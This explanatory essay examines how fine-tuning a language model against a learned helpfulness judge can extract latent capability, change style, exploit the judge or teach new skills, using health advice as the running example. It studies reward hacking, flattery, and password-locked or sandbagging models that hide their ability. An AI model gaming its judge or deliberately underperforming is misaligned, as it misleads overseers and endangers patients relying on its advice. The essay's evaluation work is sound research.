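# Fine-tuning a language model against a learned judge of helpfulness: hidden capability, surface style or exploitation of the judge

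## The procedure, the question and the possible answers

Fine-tuning against a learned judge adapts a language model so that its answers score well with a second model, which predicts what people will find helpful. Developers of chat assistants use this method widely and usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The adapted model's answers tend to look better than before, but several different changes can produce that impression, and they call for different responses. For example, a clinic considering such a model for its patients has good reason to want one that now draws on sound medical information more reliably, but little reason to want one that has merely become more soothing.

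### From base model to tuned model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The same question can therefore get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next.

The probabilities come from pretraining. A training program runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is called the base model. Pretraining does not favour true or helpful text as such. If the text includes a web forum question about a rash, the model is trained to predict whatever a user replied, even if it is nonsense.

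Fine-tuning is further training, on much less data, with a narrower aim. In its simplest form people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. The version with a judge takes three steps:

1. People read answers to a range of questions and rate them, for instance by saying which of two answers is more helpful.
2. A second model learns to predict those ratings. This is the learned judge, and the number it gives to an answer is the judge score.
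3. The starting model writes answers to many more questions, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the starting model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. After many rounds the result is the tuned model.

The starting model may be the base model or a base model already trained to imitate some good answers. In the second case, comparing the base model with the tuned model measures the combined effect of both rounds of training.

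Training uses a learned judge because optimisation needs far more ratings than people can supply. The judge copies the raters' mistakes and makes new ones on answers unlike those they rated. An evaluator therefore needs a gold measure to find out whether a higher judge score means a better answer. This is a more trustworthy measure of quality that training never used, such as grading by physicians or comparison with checked answers. A gold measure can also err, but its errors should not be ones the model has learned to exploit.

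### Cotra's question about GPT-3

Ajeya Cotra (2021), who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, clearly stated the question of what this kind of training brings out in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her example was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. She argued that GPT-3 had probably learned enough from text about symptoms and remedies to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, and certain prompts produced suggestive evidence of this. By default, though, GPT-3 continued a prompt as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how to get the best health advice GPT-3 could give when the people supervising it might know less about illness than its training text contained, and how anyone could tell that they had succeeded.

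She called a model in this position "narrowly superhuman", by which she meant better at one task than some sizeable group of people, such as paid online workers, though not necessarily better than the experts. Making the model larger did not count as a solution in her scheme, because the aim was to realise the potential of an existing model. That restriction already separates making better use of an old ability from acquiring a new one, two changes that can look the same in test scores.

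Some tasks don't need a learned judge. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trains on wins and losses, which a computer can determine exactly. Such a signal is called a verifiable reward. Giving health advice is what Cotra called a fuzzy task, one where nobody can write a rule that separates good output from bad. She doubted that imitating human examples would be enough for such tasks, because the model might be capable of better answers than the people who wrote the examples could produce.

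Cotra's nearest precedent was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. By her account, the tuned model wrote better summaries than the people who wrote the posts, but human raters could still assess their quality. When the researchers optimised too hard against the judge, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. A penalty for straying too far from human-written summaries limited this. The same procedure therefore produced both real and spurious improvement, depending on how hard the researchers optimised.

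### JUDGE and GPT-nice

A commenter on Cotra's post turned her health example into a specific thought experiment. People would label many of GPT-3's answers as either smart and helpful or dumb and unhelpful. A model called JUDGE, starting from GPT-3's internal features, would learn to reproduce those labels, and fine-tuning GPT-3 against JUDGE would yield "GPT-nice". Nobody in the exchange trained these models, but the commenter saw no reason why the procedure would not bring out at least some of GPT-3's implicit knowledge. He expected GPT-nice to both seem and be more helpful and intelligent. He allowed that the procedure might miss some of the knowledge or extract it badly, and he left open whether it would be safe with a much more powerful model.

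The commenter was apparently the alignment researcher Abram Demski. In his April 2021 post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he discussed Cotra's proposal and warned that success at it "might be bad news". The post included a close variant of the thought experiment, with a judge that predicts upvotes on question-and-answer sites such as Quora.

The comment defined implicit knowledge as any expertise that some extraction technique can bring out. Under this definition, evaluators do not have to decide what it means for a program to know something, but whether a model counts as having the knowledge depends on the technique, and with unlimited effort almost any answer will eventually turn up. A usable definition must therefore fix the effort. A latent capability is performance that a base model does not show by default but can reach by a stated method with a stated amount of effort.

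### What the base model might contain

Whether GPT-nice would give good advice depends on what GPT-3 contains to begin with, and the same commenter offered two pictures of it. In the truth-plus-noise picture, the model represents a good deal about the world and then filters it through the habits of whichever writer it is imitating. One can write this roughly as

P(answer | question) = Σ P(writer | question) × P(answer | writer, question, facts),

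where the sum runs over kinds of writer and "facts" stands for the model's own representation of how things are. A careless writer garbles the facts and a careful one reports them, but the same representation lies behind both. Training then has a modest job. It must make the careful and informed writer more probable, and a limited number of ratings could do that for questions that no rater ever saw.

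Small observations support something like this picture. GPT-3 tends to make spelling mistakes when the prompt contains them, although it spells correctly after a clean prompt. In one conversation a user posted, GPT-3 played a character called Hawking, who answered a question about plates incorrectly. GPT-3 then also wrote the user's next line, which corrected him. One such exchange proves little, since chance affects every sample, but it shows how GPT-3 can give a wrong answer in one role and a right one in another.

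In the rival view, the model holds many possible statements about medicine, both good and bad advice, and nothing inside it distinguishes them. It has no shared representation of the facts underlying what different writers say. The commenter concluded that, if so, training could produce good medical advice only with an external filter for truth, and that Cotra's project would be "basically doomed".

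Training on ratings can raise the probability of the particular good answers that raters approved. It cannot teach the model to prefer good answers on other questions, because the good answers share no internal property that training could reinforce. Starting JUDGE from GPT-3's features does not help, since those features do not distinguish good answers from bad ones either. JUDGE must then learn about truth from the raters, and it can learn only what they know. If the raters do not know the answer to a question, somebody would have to consult an expert, a reference work or a record of what happened to patients.

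The commenter suspected that GPT-3 lay somewhere between the pictures. He also expected its implicit knowledge to be spread evenly. He saw nothing special about medicine, so if GPT-3 had hidden medical competence, he thought it should also have similar hidden competence in perhaps half of all professions with at least as many members as physics.

Another participant in the thread disagreed with that last step. He thought many professional problems are simple for a computer but so complicated that people can only handle them by intuition. He imagined that a small network with 5,000 parameters could compute the severity of a drug's side effects from fifteen facts about the patient. GPT-3, trained on countless forum posts about side effects, might contain something equivalent, and so beat medical science at this one task while remaining unremarkable at others. He thought combining knowledge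 from different fields would be far harder, and that a model could learn two skills and still be many orders of magnitude short of using them together.

The first commenter replied that even if somebody could recover a diagnostic model from the statistics of GPT-3's imitations, getting GPT-3 to apply it when a patient asks would be a different task. He also argued that networks often carry over what they learn on one task to another, so combining skills should not be so hard. A GPT-nice that was good at diagnosis and at dietary advice should manage at least passable dietary advice for a particular illness. His opponent granted part of this and said he would raise his estimate that two separate skills imply their combination. The thread could not settle the matter, but it is relevant to testing a tuned model. A gain on diagnosis questions is weak evidence about questions that need both diagnosis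 and drug knowledge, so an evaluator should measure the combination directly.

### Answers that only look good

Another objection in the comments concerned the feedback rather than the base model. The objector argued that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes in fields they do not understand, so optimising for their approval is likely to produce something that looks good to them without being good. He compared this to a business owner hiring a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows roughly what he wants, but centuries of practice have not produced a dependable way for the owner to get as good a contract as an owner with legal training would. The objector expected any project that measured its success by human feedback alone to fail.

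Collecting more ratings does not fix this. Image classifiers can learn well from labels that are mostly wrong, provided the errors are scattered and the right label is still the most common one. Raters' errors about health advice are unlikely to be scattered. If most people prefer a confident reassurance to an accurate statement of uncertainty, more ratings will only teach the judge that preference more precisely. A reader commenting on Demski's post asked whether the variant with upvotes would create "GPT-Flattery". Demski still expected this kind of training to give the model an incentive to reveal information, but he conceded that in the extreme case it could make the model more deceptive.

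Cotra agreed that this was a major problem. Her post had already proposed a way to detect it, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, the experts. The less capable group supervises the training, with whatever help the researchers can devise, and the aim is to do as well as if the experts had supervised it. For translation, the trainers might be fluent in only one of the two languages, and their model would be compared with one trained by fluent bilinguals. In the discussion, she also endorsed using no data from the experts in training. For health advice, laypeople would provide the training ratings and physicians would provide the gold measure.

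### Four explanations

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels. The base model often replies, like a forum post, that plenty of people take both. The tuned model's answers get much higher scores from the judge. This difference has four possible explanations.

Extraction means that training makes the model use a latent capability by default. The base model would have given the warning if the prompt had looked like a page from a pharmacist's handbook, or in some of its repeated attempts at the plain question. After tuning, the model gives the warning whenever a user asks. The researcher who designed the JUDGE experiment expected this result.

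Style change means that training alters the length, format, tone or expressed confidence of the answers but not whether their content is right or useful. The tuned model might give the same mistaken reassurance in a list with a sympathetic opening, or the same correct warning with its points in a clearer order.

Exploitation, or reward hacking, means that training raises the judge score through the judge's errors, without a matching rise in quality. If the judge overrates answers that recommend seeing a doctor, the tuned model may add that recommendation to every answer, even one about a paper cut, and drop the specific warning about lithium. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the judge score still rises while the gold measure falls.

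New learning means that training gives the model an ability that nobody could get it to show before with any feasible amount of effort. This explanation calls for caution when applied to isolated facts, because the judge scores only what the model writes, so a fact that appears in none of its answers is never reinforced. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2023), likewise called fine-tuning less reliable for factual recall than for specialised tasks or styles, although he was writing about ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Some researchers go further and hold that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge, a claim known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. New learning is easier to imagine for skills that develop in stages, where a rare, partly successful line of reasoning scores well, becomes common, and makes it possible for the model to get a step further.

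Style change and exploitation can overlap. Fine-tuning against a judge that favours long answers will teach the model to pad, which changes its style and exploits the judge. But a style change can also improve an answer, as when a clearer layout helps a patient find the warning. The model has exploited the judge if the judge's score rose more than the quality of the answers did, whatever the answers now look like.

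More than one of the explanations can be true at once. In an invented example, physicians accept 50 of the base model's answers to 100 health questions and 70 of the tuned model's. The gain of 20 might consist of 24 answers that improved and 4 that got worse. Of the 24 improvements, 17 could be extraction, meaning that the base model also reaches those answers with a better prompt or repeated attempts. Another 4 could be style change, and would disappear once both models' answers had the same length and layout, because the physicians had been responding to polish. The remaining 3 could be new learning, still out of the base model's reach. The 4 answers that got worse could reflect exploitation if they had some of the highest judge scores. The useful question is how much of each effect the training run produced.

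Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern across four measurements. The last column compares the base model's best result on the gold measure with the tuned model's.

| Explanation | Judge score | Gold measure | Gold measure after style is equalised | Base model's best result under heavy sampling or prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Rises | Rises | Gain remains | About equal to the tuned model |
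| Style change | Rises | Flat, or rises where graders respond to presentation | Gain disappears | At least equal in content, often without special effort |
| Exploitation | Rises | Flat, falls, or rises much less than the judge score suggests | No matching gain appears | Often equal to the tuned model or better |
| New learning | Rises | Rises | Gain remains | Well below the tuned model at any feasible cost |

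All four columns are needed. The judge score shows whether the optimisation did anything, but it rises in every row and so cannot distinguish them. The gold measure is there because only a standard outside the training can expose exploitation. Style has to be equalised, for example by rewriting both models' answers to the same length, layout and tone without changing their claims, because expert graders respond to presentation too. The base model's best result is included because extraction and new learning look identical in the other three columns.

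That last measurement is also the easiest to get wrong. Asking the base model a single plain question understates what it can do and makes almost any improvement look like new learning. Heavy sampling can overstate it, because the usual statistic, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A patient who receives twenty conflicting answers about lithium is not helped by one of them being right.

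## Measuring what the base model can already do

A gain counts as extraction only if the base model could already reach it, so the evaluator first has to find out how well the base model answers when someone tries hard to get good answers from it. The base model tends to answer the plain question about lithium and ibuprofen like a forum post, so an evaluator who asks only that question may credit fine-tuning with knowledge that came from pretraining.

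Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a prompt may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary. Similarly, a prompt for the lithium question may describe a careful pharmacist but may not include a table of drug interactions.

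Bad answers from a base model don't show that it lacks a capability, because somebody may still find a better prompt. Any score for the model is therefore only a lower bound on what it can do.

### Four levels of effort

The evaluator puts the same test questions to the base model at four levels of effort:

1. The default prompt contains the question and nothing else.
2. The best prompt adds instructions or a suitable document heading, and several examples of good answers to other questions.
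3. Repeated sampling draws many answers to each question with that prompt.
4. Light fine-tuning trains the base model to imitate a few expert answers to other questions, without using the judge at all.

The evaluator should choose the prompt, the examples and the training settings on a set of questions separate from the test questions. If the evaluator tries fifty prompts on the test questions and picks the best, its high score may be due to luck.

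Medprompt, a combination of prompting techniques that Microsoft researchers tried on GPT-4 in 2023, gives an idea of how much the second level can add. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* breaks down the results on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. GPT-4 got 81.7% right with no examples in the prompt, 83.9% with randomly chosen examples, and 87.3% when the examples included written-out reasoning. Choosing examples that resembled the question raised the score to 88.4%. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order, then combining the answers, raised it to 90.2%. Together, these steps removed almost half of GPT-4's errors without changing its parameters. The final error rate was 27% lower than that of Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine.

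GPT-4 had already been fine-tuned, so this did not test a base model, and exam questions are much easier to score than conversations with patients. Still, a developer who had fine-tuned GPT-4 from 81.7% to 88% and compared the result only with the default prompt's score would have reported a smaller gain than prompting could achieve.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) makes a similar comparison for open health questions, using the same criteria as a reward in training and as guidance in the prompt. An evaluator who copies this design has to check that the criteria don't reveal answers. A general instruction to mention when a patient needs urgent care is a reasonable prompt, but a criterion that requires a warning about ibuprofen raising lithium levels gives the model the answer.

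### Repeated sampling and pass@k

Suppose that each answer the base model writes to the lithium question has a 2% chance of reaching expert level. The chance that 64 answers all fall short is 0.98^64, or about 27%. The chance that at least one of them reaches expert level, which is pass@k for k = 64, is therefore about 73%.

In practice nobody knows the 2%. The evaluator draws n answers, counts the c correct ones and calculates

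pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 100 answers are correct and k is 10, the fraction is (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or about 81%, so pass@10 is about 19%.

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives 18.3% here. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard estimator, shows that this formula's estimates are too low on average. Pass@k rises steeply and then flattens as the success rate grows, so a batch with unusually few correct answers lowers the simple estimate by more than a batch with unusually many raises it.

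*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two conditions for using the standard estimator. The n answers must be drawn independently from the model for the same prompt, and n must be reasonably large compared with k. For example, with 64 answers and k = 64, the estimate for any one question can only be 0 or 1.

The evaluator has to apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results. If a model has a 2% chance of answering each question correctly, its pass@64 is 73%. A model that always gets one question in fifty right and always gets the others wrong has the same average success rate, but its pass@64 is only 2%. On most of the questions, only the first model has any ability for training to bring out.

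Pass@k also rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99% chance of choosing the right one at least once in 16 attempts. Multiple-choice exams are therefore nearly useless for this measurement unless k is very small.

Lucky guesses are rarer with free-form answers, but a model can still reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The formula stays the same, but c includes only correct answers whose reasoning is also correct. In practice, another language model checks the reasoning.

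Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges detect bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to maths problems and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. The two larger judges' verdicts depended mostly on whether the final answer was right, so the stricter measure added little when most answers were right.

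The same researchers found that allowing longer answers could raise pass@64 by more than 50 points. A base model can fail a test because it runs out of tokens, so the evaluator should give every model the same generous limit.

No program can check health advice, so somebody has to read the answers, and 64 answers to each of 100 questions make 6,400. If a language model grades them and wrongly accepts just 3% of bad answers, it will accept at least one of 64 bad answers 86% of the time. A base model with no medical ability could then get a pass@64 of 86%. A workable compromise is for physicians to check every answer that the grader accepts. This removes the false acceptances but still misses good answers that the grader rejected, so the result is again a lower bound.

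*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes an indicator that takes fewer resources to measure. It tests how well a base model can tell answers that meet a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for a good answer) from answers that violate it. The hypothesis is that this ability predicts how much the model can gain from later training. The test is relevant to the worry that nothing inside a base model distinguishes good medical advice from bad. But recognising a good warning about lithium is easier than writing one, so the test cannot replace the other measurements.

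### A gold measure and a ceiling for open questions

To judge how good these results are, the evaluator needs a gold measure that works for open questions. The evaluator also needs a ceiling, which is the best score anyone can realistically reach on the same questions.

The best-known benchmark for health advice is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 criteria for assessing the replies. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. For the lithium question, a reply might earn 10 points for the warning and 4 for suggesting paracetamol instead, and lose 8 for saying the combination is safe.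 A reply with only the warning would score 10 out of 14, or 71%.

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But GPT-4.1 is itself a learned judge in this role, so it can be part of a gold measure only if the tuned model was not trained against it or its rubrics. That condition may not hold, because some developers now use rubric scores as a training reward.

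OpenAI also compared the models' answers with physicians' answers. In tests with models from September 2024, physicians who edited the models' answers could improve them, while physicians who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored higher than the physicians' answers.

These physician scores are too low to serve as a ceiling. Doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledged, and they also write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, expert answers averaged 94 words, compared with a typical 200 to 500 for models. A physician who gives the one essential warning in two sentences can lose points on a long rubric for everything left out.

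OpenAI published a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It consists of 525 conversations about clinicians' professional questions, and its scoring adjusts for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. About a third of the examples come from physicians who looked for weaknesses in models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. GPT-5.4 would already be above a ceiling set at the physicians' score.

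GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that includes a clinical search function. It is unclear how much of the extra 11 points came from the product's set-up and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark. OpenAI was also testing its own models. But the difference is still a reason to give the base model and the tuned model the same tools.

A panel of physicians can also compare answers directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these with answers from several models, 3,500 responses in all, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians'. This is again the company's own account, but reviewers using this method can object to errors that no rubric mentions.

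A better ceiling would combine several physicians' work. A few physicians could answer each question using reference works, matching the length and format of the models' answers, and a colleague could merge the best parts. If a strong model's answer, once corrected by physicians, scores higher than the merged answer, it should set the ceiling instead. The evaluator should fix the ceiling before seeing the tuned model's results.

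Each answer should have at least three graders, who should not know who or what wrote it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of cases had exactly two physician graders, so most disagreements were ties that could not be settled by majority.

### What the rubrics miss

A rubric measures only what its writers thought to check. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into medical answers, such as a wrong dose or a drug unsuitable for the patient, without changing the rest of the text. They scored both versions with the same rubric, and the score often stayed the same on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about as well as the safe one. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and 80% of their reviews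 concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

The rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the relevant fact, and less well on additional errors that nobody had anticipated. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking claims against retrieved sources both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers. This weakness can distort a comparison between a base model and a tuned model, because if tuning adds detail and some of it is wrong, the rubric may reward the detail and miss the errors.

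Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, looked for flaws in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, which contain 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation. Five language models checked the rubrics and judged, by majority vote, that 89% of the conversations had a rubric missing at least one criterion the question called for. That figure is uncertain because the models often disagreed and no physician checked their verdicts.

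Their finding about bundled criteria is firmer. These criteria give full points to an answer that meets at least one item on a list. When the researchers split the points among the items and regraded the same answers, scores fell by 8 to 16 points on the affected conversations. But the ranking of the six models stayed the same, and none of the differences between them changed significantly. This is a reason to trust differences between models more than absolute scores, provided the same rubric and grader produced the scores.

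*GAPS* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark, makes the more basic criticism that people chose and weighted HealthBench's criteria without formally linking them to the strength of the medical evidence. A high score therefore does not guarantee that the advice follows an authoritative guideline. Evaluators can guard against some of these problems by having physicians read a random sample of the answers in full, without a rubric.

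### The share of the gap recovered

With a ceiling in place, the evaluator can express a gain as a share of the possible improvement:

share of the gap recovered = (tuned − base) / (ceiling − base).

In another invented example, the base model scores 30 with the default prompt and 42 with the best prompt. The tuned model scores 50, and the ceiling is 70. Tuning seems to have recovered (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 50% of the gap. But the best prompt alone recovers (42 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 30%, so the base model could gain 12 of those 20 points, or 60%, from a better prompt alone. If the evaluator measures from 42 instead of 30, tuning has recovered only 8 of the remaining 28 points, or 29%.

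The other 8 points may not be new learning. If light fine-tuning on twenty physicians' answers brings the base model to 48, only 2 points remain to be explained. Even a difference of 8 could be luck, because on a test of 100 questions marked right or wrong, each of these scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The 12 points may not reflect medical knowledge either, since a good prompt also improves how the answers are presented.

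The share of the gap that the tuned model recovered depends heavily on the ceiling, and would have been 80% with a ceiling of 55. The estimate that prompting could reach 60% of the gain is more robust because it doesn't depend on the ceiling.

### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

If light fine-tuning fails to improve a base model, either the ability was not there or the method failed to find it. Greenblatt's team could tell these cases apart because they had hidden the ability themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used the score with the password as the ceiling, then tried to reach it without the password.

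Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked the others, but those from subjects outside the locked set did little. An evaluator of health advice should therefore use expert answers to the same kinds of questions as in the test.

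The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own full ability, no matter how many demonstrations it trained on. A few answers from physicians are therefore likely to reveal more about a base model than many from laypeople. Even good demonstrations left the locked model well below its full ability on one task, explaining the mistakes in a piece of code, probably because it could not imitate the demonstrations closely.

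Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, using only a signal for whether an answer was correct. In one version, the model repeatedly answered many problems and trained on its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked much less well for maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely produced a correct solution. A model locked to produce random tokens gave no correct answers to reinforce.

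Later work tested these methods under harder conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team tried to identify those two. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored both models' full performance. Training on other tasks also helped the model that underperformed on many tests, but it did almost nothing for the one that underperformed only on a set of computer security challenges.

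The experiment also shows how fine-tuning can make hidden ability look larger than it is. On the security challenges, one demonstration raised the second model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. Either the demonstration taught the model something or the password score was too low to serve as a ceiling. Some models with no hidden ability also gained 10 points. At noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the demonstration. The team also chose the stage of training with the largest gain on the test itself, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

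Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden ability by setting one component of a model's internal activity to a value from an honest reference. Across eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning. The locks behaved like a switch, with accuracy staying low until the component crossed a threshold and then rising. The component to adjust depended on whether the researchers had used prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make the model underperform.

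An ordinary base model may have no such switch, and may give poor advice because it imitates careless writers. Greenblatt and colleagues name other differences. Their locked models had usually been trained to do the task well, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring back. The weak answers also came from models that had learned to imitate the strong ones, so reinforcement learning had some good attempts to build on, which an ordinary base model might not provide. The way the ability was hidden also mattered. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

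A base model should be easier to work with in one respect, since nobody has trained it to withhold good answers and a better prompt may be enough. It is harder to tell whether light fine-tuning has found an ability or taught one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) suggests looking at how much of the model has to change. Google's Gemma learned to produce expressions of emotional distress, a behaviour the researchers already knew it had, when training could adjust just 5% of the available parameters. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds. But those are habits rather than skills, and Gemma could presumably write Greek already. The test may therefore show how close a behaviour is to the model's default behaviour, but not whether the model has the medical knowledge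 to give good advice.

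## Training the judge and checking what it rewards

The base model's results show what training could bring out, but the actual outcome depends on the judge, because the training algorithm receives no other feedback.

### From comparisons to a score

Most learned judges are trained on comparisons because picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In one of their examples, from the public dataset PRISM, a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The rating doesn't show which of these differences mattered, so the judge can learn that only from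 many other pairs.

The judge gives each answer y to a question x a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of

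loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

Suppose the raters preferred the lithium warning, but the judge scores it 1 point below a mistaken reassurance. The judge therefore assigns their choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The loss falls to 0.31 if the warning leads by 1 point, and to 0.05 if it leads by 3. Pairs that the judge already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little influence on its training.

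The loss depends only on the difference between the judge's scores for two answers to the same question. Adding 10 points to the score of every answer about lithium would not change the loss, so a score of 4.5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

The size of a difference in scores is also easy to misread, because it reflects how consistently raters prefer one answer, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters to a patient. For example, 90% of raters might prefer a neatly formatted answer to a plain one with the same content, while only 55% prefer an answer with the lithium warning to one without it, because the others don't see the point of the warning. A judge that fits these ratings perfectly adds ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, for the formatting and ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points, for the warning. If the two effects add up, a neat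 answer without the warning scores about 2 points higher than a plain answer with it.

Developers usually build such a judge by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with a scoring head that produces a single number. In the simplest case, the score for answer y to question x is r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is the list of numbers that represents the question and answer inside the model (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) and η is a list of weights. Training only η amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the φ of the two answers being compared, but developers usually train the whole network. Either way, the judge starts with the distinctions that pretraining built into φ.

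### Prompted judges, reasoning and rubrics

A language model can also judge answers without being trained on ratings. The developer gives it the question, the answers and an instruction, such as to choose the medically safer answer, and can change the standard by editing the instruction. The developer can use the verdicts directly as scores or as labels for training a scoring head. Fine-tuning against such verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that RLAIF's developers reported results on a par with those from human ratings for summaries and dialogue.

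Prompted judges differ greatly in price. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen judges with JEV, a commercial service that returns only a verdict and its probability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with little reasoning, cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments and typically took 1.9 seconds, while JEV cost 4 cents and took 0.15 seconds. Over 4,850 judgments, JEV was only 1.7 percentage points less accurate.

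But JEV was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, maths and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the verdict instead of recognising it from the text. A judge that reasons before scoring is most worth the extra computation on these tasks. *RM-R1* (2025) is designed to work this way.

A developer can also combine the two judges by accepting the cheap one's confident verdicts and sending the rest to the expensive one. On 1,610 pairs, this method sent 31% to the expensive judge and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It relies on the cheap judge being less confident when it is wrong. A wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one 84% of the time when both answers had the same style, but 76% of the time when the style was misleading. The method is therefore more likely to accept the cheap judge's wrong verdicts when style is misleading.

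With a rubric, a pharmacist can write the lithium criterion once, and a judge with no knowledge of drug interactions can then check thousands of answers against it. But a serious error can leave the score unchanged if no criterion mentions it, as Farrow, Li and colleagues found in HealthBench. Judges can also fail in ways that the rubric did not cause, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which classifies the failures of rubric judges, includes a separate category for these. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a less capable judge may accept a wrong answer because it is very long, even when the judge has the correct answer to compare it against.

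A trained scoring head gives no explanation for its scores, but it is quick and tends to be consistent. In *RMGAP* (2026), which kept correctness fixed and varied the style that users wanted, judges of this type offered the best balance between accuracy and consistency. Even the best of the 24 judges tested picked the right answer in only 70% of pairs.

### How a judge could know more than its raters

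If lay raters don't know about lithium and ibuprofen, a judge trained on their ratings might still reward the warning, for two possible reasons. People and models can often recognise good work that they could not have produced, and the judge may have relevant knowledge from pretraining.

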